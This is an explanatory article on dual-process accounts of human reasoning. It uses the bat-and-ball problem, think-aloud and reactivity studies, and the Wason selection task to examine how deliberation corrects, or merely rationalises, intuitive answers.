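# How deliberation corrects intuitive answers: dual-process accounts and the evidence from think-aloud studies

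## Intuitive answers, deliberation and recorded thinking

Dual-process accounts of reasoning distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slower, effortful deliberation. In many of these accounts, an intuitive answer comes first and deliberation sometimes revises it. Psychologists have tested that idea by timing answers, paying people to correct them, and recording what people say while they work on a problem.

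The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of "10 cents", which is wrong. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) made this the first question in his Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which has three short questions that each suggest a particular wrong answer, called a lure.

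A little algebra gives the right price. Let x be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two prices must add up to the total:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People can see that 10 cents is wrong without using algebra. If the ball costs 10 cents and the pair costs $1.10, the bat costs $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball, not the dollar the problem requires. Because this check takes only simple subtraction, a wrong answer here, unlike a wrong answer to a hard sum, raises the question of whether the person looked at it again at all.

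*Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) attributes the answer of 10 cents to people fixing on the numbers, splitting 110 cents into 100 and 10, and passing over the words "more than". *Adieu Bias* (2024), which reports work with French speakers, expresses the same mistake as an equation. In one of its problems, a park holds 140 adults and children, and there are 100 more adults than children. The correct equation is 100 + 2x = 140, which gives 20 children. The intuitive answer, 40, solves 100 + x = 140. On this account, the intuitive answer is the right answer to an easier problem. If the bat simply cost $1.00, the same quick split of the total would give the correct price for the ball.

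Frederick compares the bat-and-ball problem with two other mental tasks. Recognising your maths teacher when she walks into the classroom takes no effort, and being more alert does not help. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places (138.43) takes a procedure and the willingness to carry it out, because no answer springs to mind. The bat-and-ball problem does bring an answer to mind, but a little arithmetic can correct it, so the problem is useful for studying how the two kinds of thinking interact.

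### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

The technical names for intuitive and deliberate processing are Type 1 and Type 2. Popular books call them System 1 and System 2, labels that Stanovich introduced in 1999 and later dropped. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, advise against these labels because they suggest that each kind of thinking has its own single system in the brain. Type 1 processing in particular has many forms, including some emotional reactions, conditioned habits, perhaps some inborn routines, and skills that have become automatic through practice. For example, a fluent adult uses Type 1 processing to recall that seven eights are fifty-six, although this took many hours to learn in childhood.

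Evans and Stanovich define the two types of processing by very few features. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little or no demand on working memory, the limited capacity for holding and handling information in mind. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes to be true. For example, to check the lure, a person has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, keep that in mind while working out the price of the bat, and compare the result with the problem's wording, all without assuming the supposition is true.

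Evans and Stanovich treat most of the other features in popular descriptions as typical correlates, not defining features. Type 1 processing is usually fast, unconscious and associative, while Type 2 processing is usually slow and conscious, goes one step at a time, and works better in people who score well on intelligence tests. These features often occur together, but there are many exceptions. A person can do deliberate arithmetic quickly and carelessly, so a fast answer does not prove Type 1 processing. Both types have conscious and unconscious parts. Being "rule-based" doesn't distinguish them either, because any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense.

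Critics have objected to this looseness. Evans and Stanovich quote Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who reasoned that six either-or features yield 64 possible combinations, and that all but two would be empty if the features aligned perfectly. Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist they know of has claimed perfect alignment, and that the distinction needs only one feature that is both necessary and sufficient. The reply is logically sound, but it leaves experimenters with a difficulty, because decoupling, unlike speed, can't be measured with anything as simple as a stopwatch. Many experiments therefore study the defining features indirectly, through their correlates.

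Both intuition and deliberation can produce right or wrong answers. Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their subject is to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every right answer. Type 1 processing does well in what they call a benign environment, where a person has long practice with reliable cues. It does badly in a hostile environment, where such cues are missing or someone has arranged them for profit, as supermarkets do with their shelves. The bat-and-ball problem is a small example of a hostile environment, because its numbers readily suggest a wrong answer. Deliberation can fail because someone sets up the wrong equation, 100 + x = 110, and then solves it carefully. It can also fail because someone lacks the relevant mindware, the learned rules and knowledge that a problem calls for, and so may think for a long time without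 making progress.

### The default-interventionist account

Evans and Stanovich favour the default-interventionist view of how the two types fit together, which Evans named in 2007. Bago and De Neys (2017) describe its three-step sequence in much the same terms.

1. **A default answer.** Type 1 processing supplies an intuitive answer, quickly and with little effort. In the bat-and-ball problem this is 10 cents.
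2. **A decision whether to intervene.** The person either accepts the default or begins to deliberate. "Decision" may be too grand a word, since often the person just feels sure and moves on.
3. **A revised or retained answer.** If deliberation starts, it may replace the default with something better. It may also leave the default standing.

People skip the check because working memory is limited, so most behaviour runs on defaults. Psychologists sometimes call humans "cognitive misers" for this reason. When people face a hard question, they tend to answer an easier one instead, as when a parent judges how dangerous an activity is by how vividly an accident comes to mind. Evans and Stanovich expect deliberation to intervene when a task is difficult and new and the person cares about the result. They also give weight to the feeling of rightness, which is the confidence that accompanies a first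 answer. When a wrong answer feels right, the person has no reason to keep thinking. Temperament also matters, because some people are readier than others to check an answer that already seems fine.

To get from the default to the correct answer, a person has to override the intuition and then replace it with sound reasoning. The first step doesn't guarantee the second, since somebody may distrust 10 cents and still find nothing better. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* distinguishes four functions of deliberation: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. Justification is especially important in a study of errors, because a person who starts to deliberate may spend the effort defending the first answer.

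For a problem with a lure, the account predicts that a person who answers 5 cents should normally have thought of 10 cents first. Some rival theories instead have both types of processing start together, and De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers.

### Four courses of thought

Suppose that someone has just answered the bat-and-ball problem. Leaving aside a few oddities, the thinking behind the answer took one of four courses.

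| Course of thought | First answer | Did the person question it? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 5 cents | Perhaps, perhaps not | 5 cents |
| Wrong, then corrected | 10 cents | Yes | 5 cents |
| Wrong and never questioned | 10 cents | No | 10 cents |
| Wrong, questioned but kept | 10 cents | Yes | 10 cents |

Whoever marks the bat-and-ball problem sees only the final answer, which doesn't show how the person reached it. Someone who answers 5 cents may never have been drawn to 10 cents, or may have been drawn to it and then corrected themselves. Someone who answers 10 cents may have written down the first number that came to mind, or may have had doubts, gone over the problem again and reached the same answer.

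Suppose 100 people try the problem, and 40 answer 5 cents and 60 answer 10 cents. These totals don't show how many people corrected an error, which could be anywhere from zero to 40. The 60 who got it wrong might all have reconsidered their first answer, or none of them might have. The remedy depends on which happened. A warning or a reward for being right might help people who never reconsidered. People who reconsidered but talked themselves back into 10 cents may need the equation instead.

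*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard interpretation of cognitive reflection tests, in which a correct answer counts as a sign of reflection and a lured answer (the intuitive but wrong one) as a sign of its absence. This interpretation accounts for people who correct an intuitive error and people who never question it, but treats other cases as negligible. Byrd and colleagues call the exceptions "correct-but-unreflective" and "lured-yet-reflective". Finding out how common they are requires experiments, because test scores alone don't show whether someone reflected.

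The fourfold scheme is a simplification. People can start with the right answer and argue themselves out of it. They can also give a wrong answer that is not the lure, such as the price of the bat. They may also interpret the question differently from how it was intended. Stupple and Ball (2023), in *Explaining normative–deliberative gaps is essential to dual-process theorizing*, point out a circularity. To infer from an answer that someone deliberated, a researcher has to assume that the person understood the task as intended, but to infer that the person understood it, the researcher has to assume that they deliberated. Someone who reads the problem as "the bat costs a dollar" and answers 10 cents has misread a sentence but reasoned soundly from that reading, so further thought about the arithmetic would reveal no error. Researchers agree on the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem,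 but they disagree about the right answers to some other well-known reasoning tasks.

### Recording the thinking as it happens

Having people talk while they work is one way to see more than the last column. A concurrent protocol, or think-aloud protocol, is a record of what a person says while solving a problem. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how an experimenter presents a problem, tells the participant to say whatever comes to mind, and then studies the transcript to infer the steps that led to the solution. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, call speech concurrent when people voice information while they are attending to it, and retrospective when they answer questions about thinking they did earlier. A retrospective report therefore relies on memory, and a person who has forgotten a step may supply a plausible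 one without noticing. A response time does not depend on memory, but it cannot show whether someone spent twenty seconds correcting the lure, defending it, or rereading the question. A protocol can show what the person did in that time, and in what order.

Think-aloud protocols often consist of fragments that the reader has to piece together. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, use the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Anyone who remembers long multiplication can reconstruct the steps. Six fours are 24, so write 4 and carry 2. Six twos are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. That completes 144, which is 24 × 6. The 720 is 24 × 30, and the two lines add up to 864. The instructions ask people to voice their thoughts in this way, without explaining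 them to a listener. Researchers have studied separately whether even this much talking alters the thinking.

Someone thinking aloud about the bat-and-ball problem might say, "Ten… no, then the bat's only ninety more… five", which is a correction. Someone who says "Ten cents" and goes on to the next question seems to have made an error without questioning it. A third person might say, "Ten. A dollar and ten cents, that's a dollar ten, good." This speaker has checked that the prices add up to the right total, but not that they differ by a dollar, so the check has left the error in place and probably made the speaker more confident in the answer.

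A protocol is hardest to interpret when the speaker says only "five". The speaker may never have thought of 10 cents, or the thought may have passed too quickly to be put into words. Ericsson and Simon accept that protocols are often incomplete, and Bröder, in the textbook chapter *Methods for Studying Human Thought*, notes that thinking aloud does not capture thoughts that are hard to verbalize or that never become conscious. Type 1 processing is especially likely to go unspoken, since often only its product reaches awareness. A lure that someone says aloud and then rejects is therefore good evidence of a correction, but failing to mention the lure is weaker evidence that it never came to mind.

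## Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

A think-aloud protocol is good evidence of how people correct themselves only if talking doesn't change their thinking much. Doubts about this go back to the start of experimental psychology. Bröder recounts that its founder, Wilhelm Wundt, questioned whether one consciousness could logically split into a thinker and an observer. The best-known modern criticism of verbal reports, however, concerns the reasons people give for their behaviour afterwards.

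### Reporting the causes of one's own behaviour

People can usually give their mother's maiden name at once, but all they can say about how they remembered it is that it just came to them. They are much more fluent about why they took a job or why they like somebody. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour and asked them about it. They concluded that people often can't report accurately what influenced them, and sometimes don't even notice that they have responded. People's explanations may come from general beliefs about what causes what, rather than from any memory of their thinking, in which case they would be right only when those beliefs happened to fit.

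In one of the experiments, by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides of snakes mixed with slides of the word "SHOCK", and received an electric shock whenever the word appeared. Meanwhile they heard fake heartbeats that they believed were their own, which sped up for the word but never for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were irrelevant noise. Yet when the researchers asked them directly how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign of the change.

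In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Someone who has just changed their answer to the bat-and-ball problem from 10 cents to 5 might similarly report that they thought of 5 first. The parallel is loose because the gap is a few seconds rather than a week, but it is a reason to be wary of asking people afterwards whether the intuitive wrong answer came to them first.

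Professionals can also misdescribe their own work. In *The Think Aloud Method*, van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) warn that architects who explain from memory how they design a building may describe the tidy methods they learned in training. The book's protocol of an architect designing a children's playground is far less tidy, and it records reasoning that a finished drawing would not show. He suggests a water tap, prefers a tub the children can put their bare feet in, worries about the mess in winter, and wonders about turning the water off for the season.

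### Which thoughts people can voice

Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 with a theory of how people produce spoken reports, which they later expanded into a book. Short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, but only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. People can voice these items directly. To report something that has left short-term memory, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is slower and sometimes brings back the wrong thing. They can't report anything that was never in short-term memory, though they may guess if pressed.

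An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from memory, so has no intermediate steps to report. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 holds carried digits and partial products in short-term memory, and so can say them aloud. With enough practice, a task of many steps becomes more like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results.

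They distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to what the speaker has to do to a thought before voicing it.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices a thought that is already in words | Muttering "carry the 3" | None |
| 2 | Puts a wordless thought into words and adds nothing | Naming a shape that one is picturing | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
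| 3 | Selects, infers or explains in order to report | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | May change its course |

Think-aloud instructions are meant to elicit the first two levels. Asking for explanations produces the third, because people often act without a reason in mind and have to look for one when asked. They may then use that reason in what they do next.

Giving reasons for each move improved people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith had some people state a reason for each move while they practised on small towers. This group needed fewer moves than the others and later did much better on a tower of six disks. Wilder and Harvey had one group state their reasons aloud and another state them silently. Both groups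 used fewer moves than a control group, and they did equally well, so the improvement came from looking for reasons and not from saying them aloud.

An experimenter who wants to watch people correct themselves should therefore avoid asking "Why 10 cents?" To answer, people have to return to the problem, which may cause the deliberation that the experimenter hoped to observe.

Ericsson and Simon used the same distinction to answer Nisbett and Wilson. In one of the studies Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed, the experimenter told people, "I noticed that you took more shock than average", and asked why. Nobody could answer this from memory, because they had never compared themselves with the average. In other studies, experimenters asked people how they would have behaved in different circumstances, or questioned them long after the event. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are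 attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what a concurrent protocol is supposed to contain.

Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection, but on the bat-and-ball problem the two sides are closer than that suggests. Someone who says "Ten… no, the bat's only ninety more" is reporting what they are attending to, while someone who says "I got it wrong because the round numbers misled me" is giving a theory about what caused the error. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are strong evidence against such causal theories but hardly any against reports of what a person is attending to.

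There is also some direct evidence that people do what they say. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule before placing each card in one of two piles. The placement contradicted the stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

### Comparing people who talk with people who don't

Reactivity is a change in performance caused by having to speak one's thoughts. Researchers test for it by comparing the scores and times of a group that thinks aloud with those of a group that works on the same problems in silence. Karpf did this with 60 people who had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, decided the right choice. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but they took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared the steps of seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic with those of 64 silent students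 at Yale, and found that both groups explored much the same possibilities, including dead ends. However, the think-aloud group was small, and other investigators had collected the silent data.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, thought such checks were too weak to settle the matter. They gave 24 students four kinds of test problem, 45 of each. Each student did each kind under a different condition, so some thought aloud on a task that others did in silence. The times below are for correct answers only.

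| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time in silence | Time when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | 14 points lower | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
| Five-letter anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Raven's matrices (completing a pattern of figures) | No reliable change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

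Thinking aloud took longer on every task, though the difference was statistically reliable only for the anagrams and the gambles. The changes in accuracy are more worrying. In the gambles task, students had to pick the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize. One pair offered a 0.32 chance of $6.90 and a 0.54 chance of $4.30:

0.32 × $6.90 = $2.21

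0.54 × $4.30 = $2.32

The second gamble is better by 11 cents, which is hard to see without doing both multiplications. Russo and colleagues speculate that students who knew an experimenter was listening may have put more effort into the arithmetic instead of taking shortcuts. They also speculate that talking may have competed with remembering the partial sums in the addition task.

These results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory only in part. The theory can account for the trouble with addition, which places a heavy load on short-term memory. But the gambles should have been safe, since people can easily put numbers into words, yet their results changed the most. Raven's matrices seemed risky because people have to translate figures into words, but their results didn't reliably change. Russo and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet tell in advance which tasks were safe, so researchers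 should include a silent group in every study. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but the advice doesn't depend on them.

Asking people to report their thoughts afterwards was no safer than having them think aloud. Students who solved Raven's problems silently and then recalled their thoughts, with only their own answers in front of them, made an average of 4.6 statements per problem, compared with 17.7 for students who talked as they worked. Knowing that they would have to report later also affected students' accuracy on some tasks, often in the same direction as thinking aloud did.

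### Problems that people solve in a flash

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, found a larger effect with insight problems. People have all the knowledge they need to solve such a problem, but they tend to get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one example, a dealer in old coins sees a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." and immediately knows it is fake, because nobody alive at the time could have known when Christ would be born.

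In their first experiment, students worked on six problems. Two minutes into each one, the experimenters stopped them for a minute and a half, during which they either wrote down how they had been trying to solve it or worked on a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems, and the crossword group solved 45.8%. A second experiment added a group that worked without a break, to test whether the crossword group had benefited from the rest. The uninterrupted group solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writing group 37.3%. The rest hadn't helped, so writing about their strategies seems to have hurt the students' performance. Ericsson and Simon's theory can accommodate this result, because describing one's strategies is a Level 3 task.

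The third and fourth experiments are harder for the theory to explain, because they used ordinary think-aloud instructions. Students worked on three insight problems and three problems of similar difficulty that can be solved step by step. In the third experiment, students who thought aloud did worse than silent students on the insight problems and about the same on the others. In the fourth, the gap was 35 percentage points on the insight problems and under 2 on the step-by-step problems. Schooler and colleagues argue that insight depends on memory searches that people can't put into words, and that talking draws attention to the parts of the problem they can describe.

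Two features of the design make the 35 points hard to generalise. For the last two experiments, Schooler and colleagues picked the three insight problems that had shown the strongest effect of verbalisation in the first two. The fourth experiment reused all three, so it confirms the effect for those problems but is weaker evidence about insight problems in general. The experimenters also prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than 15 seconds. Durkin had earlier noticed that people usually go quiet just before an insight, so a prompt might interrupt them when they were about to solve the problem. Russo and colleagues had recommended practice beforehand and as few prompts as possible.

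In the fourth experiment, some students received a hint that they might be stuck in one way of seeing a problem and should try another. Talking lowered these students' scores on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on the insight problems and 29 on the step-by-step ones. Schooler and colleagues had not predicted this, but they suggest that the hint led people to search their memories for a trick even where there wasn't one. If they are right, the harm depends on how someone approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself.

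Schooler and Melcher (1995), in *The ineffability of insight*, again reported that thinking aloud harmed performance only on insight problems. Ericsson (2002) discussed such effects within the framework he had built with Simon, and contrasted them with procedures that let people express their thoughts freely. Later tests with puzzles about lilies, socks and coins found no sign that talking hurt performance. In the lilies puzzle, which closely resembles a question in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, lilies double in area every day until they cover a lake, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it.

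The bat-and-ball problem shares features with both of Schooler's kinds of problem. The obvious approach is wrong, as in an insight problem, but the correction takes only a line or two of arithmetic, which is easy to say aloud. Either of Schooler's results might not carry over, so it is better to compare thinking aloud with working silently on reasoning problems themselves, as Evans and colleagues did with syllogisms, Byrd and colleagues with verbal trick questions, and Wurgaft and colleagues with an arithmetic game.

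### Ninety-four studies together

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who talked while working with people who worked silently. For ordinary thinking aloud, the average correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In two equal groups with an overall success rate of 50%, a correlation of that size would mean that 48.5% of the talkers and 51.5% of the silent group solved the problem. Describing or explaining one's thoughts, however, reliably raised performance above that of silent controls, as it had with the Tower of Hanoi. All forms of reporting tended to slow people down.

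This is the best evidence that thinking aloud is usually harmless to accuracy, and it supports the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Studies still need silent groups, because an average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Russo's experiment, talking raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 points and lowered it on addition by 14, which would average out to a small benefit.

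The extra time also gives people more opportunity to deliberate, so an answer given four seconds into a think-aloud protocol is not equivalent to a silent answer after four seconds. Researchers who want to know how quickly people reach an intuitive answer need to time people who aren't talking.

### Thoughts that go unspoken

A think-aloud protocol can be incomplete even when talking has not affected the thinking, and comparing the talkers' scores with those of a silent control group cannot reveal the omission. Suppose 100 people think aloud while solving the bat-and-ball problem, another 100 work silently, and 40 in each group give the correct answer of 5 cents. The equal scores are some evidence that talking did no harm. But if 15 of the 40 successful talkers briefly thought of 10 cents, rejected it, and began to speak only once they had reached 5, their protocols would make them look as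 if they had been right from the start. The scores would be the same whether or not those 15 had first thought of 10 cents.

Equal scores in the think-aloud and silent groups do not fully rule out reactivity, because the comparison detects only a net change in how many people answer correctly. If talking led five people to correct a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted, but distracted five others who would otherwise have answered correctly, the totals would not change.

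Ericsson and Simon identify three reasons why a thought may be missing from a report. The person may never have attended to it. They may have attended to it but not said it, because the next thought displaced it or because the task was taking all their effort. Or they may have forgotten it, if the report is retrospective. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". In Duncker's studies, people often failed to mention a piece of information that led them straight to the right action, and de Groot noticed something similar in chess grandmasters.

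The theory also roughly predicts what a think-aloud protocol is likely to miss when someone's first words are "five cents". Recognising something familiar may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate steps to report, so a passing thought of 10 cents may leave no trace. Working out that the bat would then cost only 90 cents more than the ball requires working memory, so the numbers should pass through the same small store that people draw on when they think aloud. A protocol that opens with the right answer is therefore better evidence that the person did not work out a correction than that 10 cents never came to mind.

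Even that inference has limits, because people tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, which is also when they might be correcting an answer. The recording's timing helps, since someone who says "five" after one second has had much less time for an unspoken correction than someone who says it after twenty.

Counts of protocols are therefore best treated as limits. Suppose 40 people think aloud and answer correctly, and 12 of them say "ten" before settling on "five" while the other 28 never mention ten. Then at least about 12 people corrected their first answer, and at most about 28 were right from the start. The limits are approximate because someone who knows the trick may mention 10 cents only to dismiss it.

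## Reasoning and rationalisation in the four-card selection task

People who think aloud often give reasons for their answer, but they may have chosen it on other grounds and found the reasons afterwards, which is called rationalisation. If most deliberation works this way, even a long and sensible protocol is no sign that thinking improved the answer. Psychologists began to suspect this while studying the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

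Lucas (2007), in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*, describes the standard version of the task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People must choose which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule, so the solver should turn over the cards that could have both.

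- The A might have some other number on the back, so it needs turning over.
- The D can be left alone, because the rule is only about cards with an A.
- The 3 can also be left alone. An A on the back would fit the rule, and so would any other letter, since other letters may have a 3 as well.
- The 7 might have an A on the back, so it needs turning over.

The correct choice is A and 7, but fewer than one person in ten makes it. Most people choose A and 3, or only A. The magazine Nautilus reports that one of Wason's subjects felt "very unhappy" about the original choice but would have made it again.

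People do much better in some familiar settings. Griggs and Cox asked people in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old, and most people correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When Pollard and Evans removed the police story, people did no better than with letters and numbers. So people can pick the cards that might reveal a broken rule, at least when the situation suggests what to look for.

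### Matching bias

Wason first thought that people chose A and 3 because they were trying to prove the rule true. Evans and Lynch tested this in 1973 by adding "not" to the rule. If the rule is "if A, then not 3", someone trying to prove it true should look for an A with some other number, and so choose A and 7. People mostly still chose A and 3. Evans and Lynch concluded that people tend to choose the cards named in the rule, even when it contains "not", a tendency called matching bias.

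| Rule | What would break it | Correct cards | Cards named in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A with another number | A and 7 | A and 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A with 3 | A and 3 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | Another letter with another number | D and 7 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | Another letter with 3 | D and 3 | A and 3 |

For "if A, then not 3", matching gives the correct answer. A person can therefore solve that version without any insight into the logic.

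Evans attributes these choices to two quick effects of language. The word "if" draws attention to the case in which the condition holds, and "not" leaves attention on whatever it denies. For example, "Today I did not go shopping" is still about shopping. In a later study, Evans, Clibbens and Rood used cards that expressed the negatives in words, such as "not 3" in place of 7, so that every card contained something named in the rule. Matching bias decreased, but people didn't choose the correct cards any more often.

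Oaksford and Chater doubt that matching is an error. They argue that people choose the cards likely to be most informative, and that in everyday life these are often the ones a rule names, because most things people make rules about are rare. Suppose that 10 people in a village of 1,000 ate a certain berry, 20 people have a rash, and somebody suspects the berry always causes the rash. If the suspicion is right, 10 of the 20 people with a rash (50%) ate the berry. If the berry and the rash are unrelated, only about 1% of them did. Asking one person with a rash whether they ate the berry, which corresponds to turning over the 3, is therefore quite informative. Asking one person without a rash, which corresponds to turning over the 7, is much less informative, because the chance that this person ate the berry is zero if the suspicion is right and only about 1% if the two are unrelated.

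This is a good defence of the habit, but it supports the answer less well, because the rule in Wason's task concerns only four cards and turning over the 7 could show that the rule is false.

### Reasons that change while the choice stays the same

In 1972 Goodwin and Wason asked people to justify their choices in writing. Those who chose correctly wrote about proving the rule false, while those who made the usual errors wrote about proving it true. This seemed to show that people who understood the task got it right.

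Wason and Evans cast doubt on that interpretation in 1975 by giving the same people both "if A, then 3" and "if A, then not 3". As Lucas describes the results, people tended to choose A and 3 both times, but they talked about disproving the negative rule, where matching happens to be correct, and about proving the affirmative one. If an understanding of disproof had led them to the right cards for the negative rule, it should have helped them with the affirmative rule too.

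People also tended to explain a choice by mentioning the value named in the rule, a tendency Wason and Evans called secondary matching bias. With the rule "if A, then 3", someone might say they chose the A card because a 3 on the back would prove the rule true. With "if A, then not 3", they might say a 3 would prove it false. Only the second explanation looks like logical insight, although both depend on thinking of a 3.

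Wason and Evans proposed in 1975 that an unconscious matching process determines which cards people choose and that a separate, conscious process then justifies the choice. Evans and Stanovich count the 1975 paper among the origins of dual-process theories of reasoning. In Wason and Evans's account, deliberation supplies a reason to keep the intuitive answer, which is a smaller role than it has in the default-interventionist account.

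The changing reasons suggest, but don't prove, that matching determined both choices. "If A, then not 3" forbids only an A with a 3, while "If A, then 3" forbids an A with any other number, which is harder to picture. Some people may therefore have chosen the right cards for the negative rule by reasoning, then failed with the harder, affirmative one. They also gave their reasons as justifications, so the general doubts about people's explanations of their own behaviour apply to those reasons.

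To study justification separately from choice, Evans and Wason (1976) gave different groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident that their reasons were right. This is strong evidence that a fluent, confident justification doesn't show that an answer is correct or that the stated reasons produced it. It is weaker evidence about how people choose for themselves, because being told that a solution was correct gave them a good reason to look for support.

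### Whether people think more about the cards they choose

According to a later version of the theory, people quickly settle on the cards that seem relevant and then think mainly to justify choosing them. In 1996 Evans predicted from this that people would spend more time on the cards they choose than on those they reject. If they instead worked out the consequences of turning over each card, he argued, they would spend about the same time on all four.

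Evans presented the task on a computer and asked people to point the mouse at whichever card they were considering. They spent longer on the cards they chose, by up to 13 seconds. Roberts objected that people could look at a card and reject it before moving the mouse, or leave the mouse on one card while thinking about another. They might also hesitate before clicking, which would add time only to the chosen cards. When he redesigned the task to remove these problems, the difference disappeared. When he asked people to mark the cards they did not want, they spent longer on the rejected ones.

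In *Inspection times and the selection task*, Ball, Gale and colleagues (2003) used an eye tracker instead of a mouse. Lucas, who worked on the study, describes the procedure in her thesis. Students at the University of Derby each saw four problems, one for each combination of affirmative and negative parts in the rule, while a camera recorded their gaze position 50 times a second.

| Experiment | Students | How they answered | Average time on a chosen card | Average time on a rejected card |
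|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Pointed to the cards they wanted | 2.16 s | 0.90 s |
| 2 | 30 | Pressed a button when ready, then pointed | 5.33 s | 3.34 s |
| 3 | 31 | Pointed to "yes" or "no" for every card | 2.74 s | 2.10 s |

In the first experiment, pointing with the mouse added perhaps half a second to the looking time recorded for chosen cards. The second experiment excluded that time, and the third required people to point for every card. Looking times were still longer for chosen cards in both, so pointing can't fully explain Evans's result. But the difference was small in the third experiment, and less consistent. The people who chose a card had looked at it longer than the people who rejected it for 15 of the 16 cards in the first experiment, but for only 9 of the 16 in the third, about what one would expect by chance.

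A difference of about a second also seems short for constructing a justification. People looked back at the rule seven or eight times per problem, so Lucas wondered whether they were justifying their choices while looking at it. In another experiment, she gave 30 students half a minute to memorise each rule, then took it away and showed them the cards. The difference was still only 0.39 seconds. She concluded that people justify their choices very quickly, perhaps because they immediately think of the value named in the rule as a possible value on the back of the card.

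### What people say about the cards

Eye movements show which card someone is looking at, but not what they are thinking about it. Evans had recorded people thinking aloud in 1995, though in groups of only three to five. In 2005, Lucas and Ball published two larger experiments with 30 students in each. The students first watched a video of someone thinking aloud while rebuilding a pyramid. They then thought aloud while solving the same four kinds of problem as in the eye-tracking study, and the experimenter gently prompted anyone who fell silent for long.

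Two people independently counted how often each student mentioned a card's visible side and, separately, what might be on its back. They left out what students said while announcing their final choices, because that would have inflated the counts for the chosen cards. Their counts agreed in at least 95% of cases. In one experiment students named only the cards they wanted to turn over, and in the other they had to decide "yes" or "no" for every card.

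| Average mentions per card | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Visible side, naming only chosen cards | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Hidden side, naming only chosen cards | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Visible side, deciding on every card | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Hidden side, deciding on every card | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Students said more about both sides of the cards they chose than about those they rejected, as Evans's theory predicts. Lucas argues that students thought about the hidden sides mainly to confirm their choices, because otherwise they would often have discussed a card's hidden side and then rejected the card.

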